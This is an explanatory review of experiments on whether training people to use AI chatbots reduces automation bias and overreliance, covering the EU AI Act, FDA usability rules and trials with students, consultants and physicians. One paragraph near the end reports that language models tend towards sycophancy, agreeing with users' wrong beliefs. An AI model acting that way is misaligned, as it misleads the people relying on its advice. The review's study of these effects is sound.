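People who know about automation bias can still fall for it. The FDA wants evidence that training reduces a risk, but Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors after training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act also puts too much weight on what providers do and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

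Private users get no training under these rules. VDE, a German technology association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". The woman asking a chatbot about her headache at home is neither a deployer nor a member of the chatbot company's staff. The duty probably doesn't cover students who use a chatbot for their own essays either, because they aren't using it on the university's behalf. Many employees will get some instruction, but nobody has to show that it worked.

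### Does the device rule suit chatbots?

The FDA's method starts with a device's intended use. An insulin pump delivers insulin, so its manufacturer can work out who will use it and which mistakes would be dangerous. People use the same chatbot for recipes, tax questions and sudden headaches, so no list of critical tasks could cover every use. A researcher can still list the critical tasks for one common use, though a good test result would apply only to that use. For health questions, the tasks might include mentioning the most worrying symptom, noticing advice to seek urgent care, and following that advice.

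The training rule is easier to transfer to AI, because it requires knowing only who the users are and what training they get. Most people get little or no training in using a consumer chatbot, so participants in a study of its effects on the public shouldn't get any. If a hospital gives its nurses the same chatbot with a compulsory course, those nurses are a separate user group and need their own test. Nurses who also use it at home are still trained, so the public includes some trained users.

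A chatbot's mistakes are harder to test than a pump's controls because they may not occur during the test. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and 15 participants have one conversation each, there is about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) that none of them sees any, so the test probably won't show whether people notice bad advice. The FDA advises manufacturers to include rare situations if an error in them could cause serious harm. This is a good reason to seed the chatbot's answers with errors, even in a study that otherwise leaves the product as it is. The researchers should then report how people respond to an error separately from how often errors occur, since they set that frequency themselves.

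Frequent updates are a more serious problem. The FDA wants the final test to use the final design, but a chatbot may never have one. The lesion example doesn't help much here, because a chatbot's answers are a large part of its interface. A new model may lead to more questions, fewer warnings or more certain-sounding answers, even if the buttons stay the same. At the town hall, the FDA's Anthony Maiorana acknowledged that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex device. A company could repeat a small user test after each major model change, but it would still have to decide which changes are major.

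Most chatbot companies don't have to do any of this. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and sellers of general chatbots usually say their products aren't for diagnosis. European classification also depends on purpose. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants, and warns that "It is just a chatbot" isn't a legal analysis. So a company that builds a diagnostic tool on a general model may have to test it with users, while millions of people can ask the underlying chatbot the same medical questions without any such test.

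## Does training change the measured benefit of AI?

Training people first can raise the measured benefit of AI, but not reliably. In some experiments, training added nothing to the benefit people got from the tool, and at one company, a compulsory routine for using AI was associated with worse work.

### Ten minutes of training for law students

Chen and Bao gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam, which asks students to find the legal problems in a set of facts. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

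Students with access but no training did no better than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027 in the March 2026 version of the paper), but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.51, so the training could have raised grades by anywhere from almost nothing to half a letter grade.

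If Chen and Bao had run only the first two groups, they would have concluded that a language model doesn't help law students in exams. The 0.27 compares two groups that both had AI, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI for trained students. No group took the lesson and then worked without the model, so the results can't show how much of the gain depended on the model.

Training also raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. Chen and Bao's principal-stratification estimates suggest that the lesson worked mainly by getting more students to use the model and less by making existing users better at using it, but the confidence intervals are wide.

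Rough arithmetic gives a reason for caution about that split. If the whole 0.27 came from the extra 15% of students who used the model because of the lesson, each of them would have gained 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or nearly two letter grades, which is a lot for ten minutes of training. If everyone in the 41% gained equally, each would have gained about 0.66 points, which is easier to believe. The result is therefore weak evidence that simply reminding students about the model would have worked as well as the lesson.

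Even after much longer training, people using AI haven't always produced better legal work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial in which law students completed four realistic assignments, such as drafting a contract, two with GPT-4 and two without. According to The Hindu, all 60 students first had several hours of training on GPT-4. GPT-4 improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently, but it made them much faster, cutting the time to draft a complaint by 32% on average. Because every student was trained, the trial measured AI's benefit to trained users but not how much the training contributed to it.

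### Two trials with physicians

Two trials with physicians resemble a direct test of training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The physicians listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what they would do next. Experts then graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

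Goh and colleagues did not teach the physicians in their study how to prompt. They considered this realistic because health systems were already offering chatbots with little or no training for staff. They also let the physicians use the chatbot however they liked, to reflect clinical practice.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran a similar trial in Pakistan. All the physicians had training in AI, including language models, before they were randomly assigned to work with or without access to one.

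| | United States, no AI training | Pakistan, AI training for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | 50 | 60 (58 finished) |
| **Time for up to six cases** | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| **Score with AI** | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| **Score without AI** | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| **Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval)** | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
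| **Model working alone** | 16 points above physicians without AI | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |

The 25.5-point gap between the two trials' differences can't safely be credited to training, because the physicians without AI also scored very differently, 74% in one trial and 42.6% in the other. Training in AI can hardly have made the Pakistani physicians so much worse at diagnosing patients without it. The physicians, the cases or the grading must have differed, and any of these could also change how much AI helps.

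The Pakistani physicians had more room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain why they gained more from access to the model. In the American trial, the model alone beat unaided physicians by 16 points, and giving physicians access closed about an eighth of that gap. In Pakistan the gap was about 39 points (27.5 + 11.5), and access closed about 70% of it. Training isn't the only other possible explanation. Physicians who are less sure of their own diagnosis may be readier to accept the model's. The Pakistani trial also began a year after the American one ended, by which time physicians may have had more practice with chatbots.

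Experience with language models could matter even without training. In the American trial, 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The estimated effect of access was −0.5 points for this group and +5 points for physicians with more experience. Both confidence intervals include zero and overlap heavily, so the trial can't show whether experience helped.

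A third trial shows how much results can vary for reasons other than training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, again with either GPT-4 or conventional resources alone. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and physicians who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* contrasts this result with the 2-point difference in diagnosis and lists the type of task, the available information and the scoring among the possible reasons.

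Qazi and colleagues conclude that their result underscores a "critical need for AI education". Their trial gives a good estimate of how access affected trained physicians, but it included no untrained physicians, who might have gained just as much. The researchers would have had to randomize training as well as access to find out whether training increased the benefit.

Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help physicians get more from the model. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, physicians may instead have stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, and training in prompting wouldn't necessarily fix either problem. The model alone scored 92%, but with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, so the score doesn't show what a typical physician's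 question would produce.

Another option is to change the product. In response to Goh and colleagues' result, *From Tool to Teammate* introduced a version of GPT-4 with hidden instructions for working through a diagnosis with a physician. If a hospital adopted such a tool, those instructions would be part of the product.

### Teaching people to reason

The trial that Asirvatham and colleagues ran at Bocconi University with OpenAI does have all four groups, but it taught causal reasoning rather than how to use AI. Some of the 1,053 first-year students played a game in which they practised setting out a chain of causes and effects, explaining why each link should hold, and saying what would show that it didn't. The game didn't cover how to write prompts or warn students about ChatGPT's errors. The other students played a placebo version.

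Everyone then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on getting more alumni to know about and use the university's merchandise shop. Only some had ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Twenty master's students rated the advice from 1 to 5, with three reading each answer. The researchers also scored the reasoning in each text. The effects on reasoning below are in standard deviations, and the effect on the rating is in points.

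| Outcome | Lesson alone | ChatGPT alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining why a cause has its effect** | +0.55 | No clear effect | Positive |
| **Saying what would disprove a claim** | +0.85 | No clear effect | +0.20 |
| **Coherent chain of causes and effects** | +0.15 | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| **Rating from 1 to 5** | Slightly negative | +0.86 | No clear effect |

Whether training changes the benefit of AI therefore depends on the outcome measured. ChatGPT improved the coherence of students' logic by 0.45 standard deviations without the lesson and by 0.93 with it (0.45 + 0.48), so the lesson roughly doubled the benefit. But ChatGPT raised the rating by about the same amount with or without the lesson.

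Asirvatham and colleagues attribute the difference to how raters scored the answers. Raters preferred answers with more ideas and coherent logic, and ChatGPT supplied both. They gave lower scores to answers that departed from the usual solutions, and the lesson had made students' ideas more varied. The researchers argue that universities and employers should reward such variety more. That may be right for open-ended problems, but some of the unusual ideas may have been worse advice for the shop. ChatGPT also moved students' answers closer to the recommendations of three people who knew the subject, one of whom managed the shop.

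A later summary by Asirvatham and colleagues calls the combination "a net benefit", because at least one of the two treatments improved each outcome and neither made any outcome worse. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes the effects as complementary. Both descriptions fit the full list of outcomes, but students did not need the lesson to get the higher rating.

Although the trial was large, the researchers randomised 13 whole classes instead of individual students. This left about three classes in each group, so one unusually good class could noticeably affect a result. They also explicitly told trained students to use what they had learned, so some of the change in reasoning may have come from following that instruction rather than from a lasting habit. Greater use of ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the interactions, because 92% of trained students with access and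 88% of the others with access said they had used it as instructed.

### Guidance for students who learn with AI

Studies of learning usually take the AI away before testing students. This makes them a stricter check on whether guidance helps, because a student can produce excellent homework with a chatbot and learn little from it.

Gallegos ran two trials with about 300 econometrics students in Chile, all of whom could use the same course chatbot. Before the midterm, a third of the students got three emails that introduced the chatbot, gave an example of how to study with it and reminded them to use it. The emails raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but didn't improve grades. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them the guidance emails described earlier. These emails raised final-exam scores by 0.21 or 0.22 standard deviations,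 depending on the estimate, and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points.

The guidance emails advised students to use the chatbot as a tutor and gave them ready-made prompts for producing practice questions and getting feedback. The share of students who used the chatbot as a tutor rose by 10 percentage points. Scores improved on questions that required students to write out their reasoning, but did not detectably change on multiple-choice questions. One would expect this pattern if students had practised working through problems.

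Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The final-exam result supports the claim that guidance matters. The emails also brought in new users, again about 11% of students, but each would have had to improve by about 1.9 standard deviations to account for the entire gain. If the emails worked by changing how students used the chatbot, most of the benefit probably went to students who would have used it anyway.

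The midterm result is much weaker evidence against adoption. Even if each new user had gained half a standard deviation, a large effect, the average across all students would have risen by only about 0.055 standard deviations. With 101 students in one group and 202 in the other, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.12, so the trial would almost certainly have missed a gain that small.

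Similar advice failed in a trial by Franco and colleagues (2026) with students learning Esperanto at the University of Nottingham, which Contractor and Reyes describe in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The 572 students had a 15-minute lesson, then about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could only browse the web, a second could use ChatGPT freely, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written guidance on using it to learn.

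On a 15-question test without AI, students who had used unrestricted ChatGPT scored 0.04 standard deviations above the web group, and students who had used ChatGPT with guidance scored 0.12 below it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both amount to less than a quarter of a question. Guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT. But both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions than the web group, which may have offset any gain from better explanations.

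Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomised how learners used the same or a similar AI tool. The table shows how much steering learners' use of AI changed their scores on a later test without AI, compared with learners whose use was not steered. The last two figures come from subtracting one AI group's result from the other's.

| Learners | What steered them | Change in score (standard deviations) |
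|---|---|---|
| Construction-engineering beginners | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Econometrics students in Chile | Guidance emails | +0.22 |
| High-school mathematics students in Turkey | A chatbot that withheld direct answers | +0.18 |
| Secondary-school pupils reading texts | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Programming students in Munich | A chatbot designed as a tutor | −0.06 |
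| Esperanto learners in Nottingham | Written guidance | −0.16 |

Only the prompt sequence, the emails and the written guidance taught people how to use AI. In the other three experiments, researchers changed the chatbot or the task, as a product designer or teacher might. A positive figure in the table doesn't prove that AI helped. The Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below classmates without AI, and those whose chatbot withheld answers scored 0.01 below. That change to the chatbot removed the harm but left students about where they would have been without AI. The largest gain comes from one of the smallest studies, which had 95 students.

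Students can benefit from AI without guidance. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, where more than 80% of students already used AI. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and about half could use AI. The researchers told everyone to study as they normally would for a college assignment. Those with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

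Untrained students may have done well because most of those who used ChatGPT already used it in the way that guidance usually recommends, so a lesson would have had less to change. Chat logs show that 61% of the students who used ChatGPT had it explain things or comment on their work, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. That comparison involves only about six students, who chose how to use the tool.

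### A routine that went with worse work

In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues report a Microsoft field experiment that tested both a rule for using AI and a lesson about it. The 388 participants were employees of a large American retailer, and all had the same AI tool. Some worked in pairs and had to follow a set procedure for using the AI together. These pairs produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality, than employees who used the AI as they liked.

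Other employees received training that encouraged them to treat the AI as a "thought partner" instead of a tool. This training was associated with higher quality among the best individual documents, which doesn't mean the typical document improved. Trained employees' beliefs about AI also became more positive during the session, but Farach and colleagues think this was probably a recovery from the effects of an earlier part of the experiment.

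The experiment's design makes both findings tentative. Some conditions ran in the morning and others in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain part of any difference between them. Dropout rates also differed between conditions. A language model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length, which is a particular problem if a procedure leaves people less time to write. Everyone had AI, so the experiment can't show whether any way of using it is better than working without it.

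Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more structure is always better. Following a procedure for using AI takes time and attention away from the work, and two people who have to use the AI together also have to coordinate. A company that tested its AI tool only with this procedure might have blamed the tool for the poor documents.

### Which features of training go with gains?

None of these experiments varied only the content of training, so the features that seem to matter are only patterns across a few studies. The length of training doesn't obviously matter. Law students improved after ten minutes and econometrics students after three emails, while Choi and colleagues' trial included several hours of training and found only slight gains in quality.

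Specific instructions look more promising. The Chilean students got prompts they could use on the material for their next exam, and the construction-engineering students got a sequence of prompts for the slides they were studying. Encouragement to use the Chilean chatbot, by contrast, produced no detectable gain.

People may also need time to use what they learn. Students in Chile could try out the prompts while they revised, whereas the Esperanto learners had about 20 minutes to follow the advice and practise a new language. A better way of studying can easily take more time than it saves when somebody first tries it. If so, a short laboratory session will underestimate the value of training. Testing people before they have had time to forget a lesson causes the opposite error.

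How much training helps also depends on how people would have used the AI otherwise. A lesson can do more when many people ignore the tool, as the law students did, or have it do their work for them. As more people learn good habits through experience, the same lesson should add less. The lesson also has to improve something the study measures, as the Bocconi results show.

What people have to do probably matters more than whether they have a choice. The secondary-school pupils who had to take notes learned more than those who only used the AI. Taking notes makes pupils think about the text. Comparing the retailer's employees, who had to follow a procedure, with the Chilean students and the law students, who could ignore the AI, might suggest that voluntary use is better. But a procedure for sharing a chatbot may mostly create extra work.

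Other evidence for training comes from people who are already good at using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University spent three days learning how language models work, using either the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but students with little skill in prompting and checking AI gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who would benefit.

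Anand and Idan recommend that firms teach these skills in short courses, but they didn't test such a course. Students rated their own skill before the experiment, and those who rated it highly may have differed in other ways, such as enthusiasm for the subject. The researchers randomly gave some beginners a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. The roadmap made results less unequal, but it offered guidance about the subject rather than about AI.

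Even training that has a lasting effect on how people use AI may not improve their results. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction at the start of a programming course in Toronto improved how students prompted AI for help with learning, and that the improvement lasted until the final exam. The experiment measured students' prompts but not how much programming they had learned. In Nottingham, guidance also changed how students used ChatGPT but did not improve their test scores.

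## Does training reduce overreliance?

Training can make people better at getting answers from an AI without making them better at noticing wrong ones. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those trained to prompt GPT-4 did the best work on tasks where the model was reliable and made the most mistakes on tasks where it wasn't. However, the difference in mistakes between trained and untrained users could be due to chance.

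### Better prompts and more wrong answers

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). Videos and documents in the overview explained and illustrated effective ways to use the tool.

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead the model. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. A consultant who pasted everything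 into GPT-4 would get the wrong recommendation.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality on the shoe tasks (1 to 10)** | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Correct answers on the misleading case** | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| **Average time on the misleading case** | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| **Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10)** | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised scores by 1.31 points without the overview and by 1.48 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). Specialists in shoe design who graded the same work also gave the overview group slightly higher marks, although the p-value for that difference ranged from 0.049 to 0.070, depending on the statistical model.

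On the misleading case, both groups with GPT-4 clearly did worse than the group without it. The evidence that the overview added to the harm is weaker. The overview group did 10.6 points worse than the other GPT-4 group, but the standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point better to about 23 points worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' own tests give p-values between 0.082 and 0.095, which are significant only at the lenient 10% level.

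On the misleading case, consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. On the shoe tasks, they took about four minutes longer to reach the last question, though that difference could be due to chance. So the overview probably didn't just make people quicker at using the tool. Consultants who had it may have spent less time comparing the model's answer with the interviews in the misleading case, but the shorter time doesn't prove this.

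Greater use of the model is an unlikely explanation, because 97.6% of the consultants with access to GPT-4 used it at least once.

Graders who didn't know the right answer rated how coherently each recommendation was argued. They preferred the ones written with GPT-4, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who reads only the final memo could therefore find a wrong recommendation more convincing when its author had used AI.

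Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the misleading case was a single task, and newer models may well solve it. Their phrase "jagged frontier" means that an AI can do some tasks but not others that people find similarly difficult. They expect the frontier to keep moving, so a lesson that lists what one model gets wrong will go out of date.

A company would have had good reason to give everyone the overview if it had tested only the shoe tasks, but might have cancelled it if it had tested only the business case. Neither test would have been a fair trial of training in general, because the overview mainly taught people how to operate the model rather than when to doubt it.

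### A few minutes on what ChatGPT gets wrong

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried that second kind of lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The comparison group read only the general introduction, which took about a minute.

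Each student then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, students first chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined it, they picked from four other options. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the averages and test statistics that Puppart and Aru report.

| | Introduction only | Text on limits | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
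|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted wrong answers** | 55.9% | 48.7% | −7 (−27 to 13) |
| **Rejected right answers** | 19.1% | 36.8% | +18 (2 to 33) |

The text clearly increased underreliance. Its effect on overreliance is much less certain than the paper's title implies, because the interval includes both a large reduction and a moderate increase.

One plausible explanation is that the text simply made students warier of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because general wariness should have reduced overreliance too. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall by 7 points, and with so few students, the true changes in the two rows could easily be the same size.

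The students don't seem to have thought harder, either. Both groups took about 1.6 minutes per puzzle to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer. Across both groups, students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right answers also rejected more. Taking more time doesn't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. They may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If so, the lesson repeated a general warning without giving them a way to find the mistake in a particular puzzle. They also couldn't apply the advice on prompting, because they saw screenshots and couldn't use a chatbot themselves.

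The researchers told participants that the study was about students' motivation in solving puzzles. This was a sensible precaution against the demand characteristics that worried Orne, but a text full of ChatGPT's mistakes must still have given some students a hint of the study's real purpose.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin warned people about a specific situation, which may be more useful than telling them that an AI is sometimes wrong.

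General warnings in a product may have the same weakness as general lessons. In an experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about risks reduced people's trust in language models for health questions by 0.45 standard deviations, but it didn't make them more confident overall about when to rely on the models. People who scored well on a test of AI literacy did become more confident in their decisions, while those who scored badly mostly lost trust. These results don't show whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers.

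### Practice at finding mistakes

Practice at finding an AI's mistakes might reduce overreliance more than being told about them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI classified each review and highlighted the words that had influenced its decision.

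Participants judged 10 reviews, worked through 8 practice reviews, and then judged 10 more. During practice, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI. They said whether its verdict was right, corrected its highlights, and then found out what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same 8 reviews without feedback.

The accuracy of the people who practised debugging fell from 67% to 63%. They became slightly worse at using good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the advice 38% of the time before the practice and 30% afterwards. They also didn't become better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards.

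This doesn't show that debugging caused the decline. The changes from the first 10 reviews to the last 10 didn't differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that got no feedback. Without that group, the researchers could easily have blamed the lesson. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on a study expected to take 30, and tired people may do worse whatever they practised.

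These participants' main problem was trusting the AI too little, not too much. The AI was correct on eight of every 10 measured reviews, but they guessed six. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%, while participants averaged 64% over the two sets. Training that focuses on an AI's weaknesses is unlikely to help people who already trust it too little.

The practice may also have given a false impression of the AI's accuracy. He and colleagues balanced the practice reviews so that the advice was wrong in four of eight, compared with two of 10 in the measured sets. Somebody who took the practice as typical would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance. Showing people many errors gives them more chances to learn what errors look like, but it also teaches them that errors are common. An instructor can counter that impression by telling them the real error rate.

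Feedback doesn't always overcome people's readiness to accept advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which participants found out whether a language model had helped or misled them. Their reliance fell to roughly chance only if they learned the model was consistently unhelpful and were very confident in their first answer. People who don't know the answer have less to fall back on, so knowing the AI is unreliable helps them less.

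### A two-hour workshop

The most encouraging result comes from a French middle school, where students practised recognising poor answers and responding to them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for 76 students aged about 13 to 15 on how language models work and fail. In small groups, the students predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

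Two days later, these students and 40 others who hadn't attended the workshop did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt that the student could use or replace. Half of the prompts left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, but the researchers didn't tell the students this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Used a poor prompt as suggested** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
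| **Used a good prompt as suggested** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt** | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| **Final score out of 20** | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group rejected more poor prompts but not significantly more good ones, unlike the Estonian students, who also rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers. These results suggest better judgement, but greater wariness in general could also explain them, since the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.228).

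What students did next is stronger evidence. Those who had attended the workshop asked roughly twice as many follow-up questions when a poor prompt had probably led to a poor answer. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Students without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good suggested prompt with their own than when they used it. Workshop students had no such drop, which suggests that rejecting a suggestion is less risky for people who have learned to write a good alternative.

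Accepting a poor prompt differs somewhat from accepting a wrong answer, and few students outside an experiment get a ready-made prompt to accept or reject. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable rather than students at random, so the classes may have differed in science ability. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

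The workshop students' questionnaire answers changed very little, even though their behaviour differed from the other students'. Among all 116 students, what they said about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well they did. A school that evaluated the workshop with a survey would probably have concluded that the workshop made little difference.

Prompting lessons can also reduce errors in the AI's advice. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after a prompting lesson, which was either general or specifically about sycophancy. After the lessons, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants'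 own mistakes, so its advice improved. Some errors from the conversation still ended up in the advice.

People can make fewer mistakes without becoming more sceptical if they give the chatbot more relevant information. In the invented chatbot study, Team B's participants did better partly because they mentioned the stiff neck and got better advice. A researcher who measured only how often participants rejected bad advice would miss this benefit.

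### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A few minutes or even two hours of training may be too little. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

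The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half's recommendations had no added errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Despite twenty hours of training, physicians in the group given some erroneous advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

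The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, or the same 28 that the trained physicians lost. The researchers would have needed to randomly assign both the training and the errors to find out.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. The standard error of the 14-point difference is about 2.9 points. With 22 physicians in each of four groups, the standard error of training's effect on that difference would be about 4.1 points, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 11.5 points. A course that cut the loss from 14 points to 7 would be worthwhile, but 88 physicians would probably not be enough to detect its benefit.

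### Is it automation bias or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician with no firm opinion who reads a wrong suggestion isn't overriding any judgement of her own, and she might do just as badly if the suggestion came from a colleague or a textbook.

The objection matters because the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But physicians in the comparison group had better advice, which may explain part of the gap.

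Suppose a physician scores 60% on a case without AI and 90% with good AI advice. Given bad advice, she recognises every error, ignores the advice and scores 60% again. She has shown no automation bias, yet she scores 30 points lower than a colleague who got good advice on the same case.

The real loss of about 28 points is close to the 27.5 points that trained physicians gained from access to GPT-4o in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the physicians and possibly the cases were different. Still, it shows that the loss could have come from physicians falling back to roughly what they could do alone, or from bad advice making them do worse than that.

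Adding a group without AI to the design would show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. Having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the recommendation would show how often they abandon a correct one. Giving some physicians the same wrong suggestions under a colleague's name would show whether it matters that the suggestions come from an AI.

The objection matters most when choosing a remedy. A lesson on automation bias could help physicians who give up correct diagnoses too easily, but those who don't know enough to recognise an error need a better source of information or a second opinion.

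### How often the AI is wrong

Whether a lesson helps depends both on how it changes people's reliance on the AI and on how often the AI is wrong. In many experiments, the researchers choose that error rate.

A hypothetical lesson cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 60%, but also cuts acceptance of right advice from 95% to 85%. Anyone who rejects the advice answers alone and is right 60% of the time.

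When the AI is right, 95% of untrained people accept its answer and 60% of the rest find the right answer themselves, so 98% end up right. Among trained people, 85% accept the answer and 60% of the rest find it themselves, so 94% end up right. Training lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points in these cases.

When the AI is wrong, only people who reject its answer can be right. Untrained people reject 20% of wrong answers, and 60% of those who reject are right, so their accuracy is 12%. Trained people reject 40%, which at the same 60% rate gives 24%. The lesson therefore raises accuracy by 12 percentage points when the AI is wrong.

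| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy without the lesson | Accuracy with the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.7% | 90.5% | −3.2 |
| 10% | 89.4% | 87.0% | −2.4 |
| 25% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 59.0% | +4.0 |

If e is the share of advice that is wrong, the lesson's gains and losses cancel out when 4(1 − e) = 12e, so e = 25%. Two teams could therefore teach the same lesson to the same kind of people, see the same behaviour, and reach opposite conclusions because one set the AI to be wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 50%.

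If people are right 60% of the time when they work alone, both groups in the bottom row would do better without the AI, which is wrong half the time. The lesson raises accuracy in that row only by reducing the harm from using the AI. In this example, trained people are more accurate than both untrained users and people working alone only if the AI is wrong between 25% and about 49% of the time.

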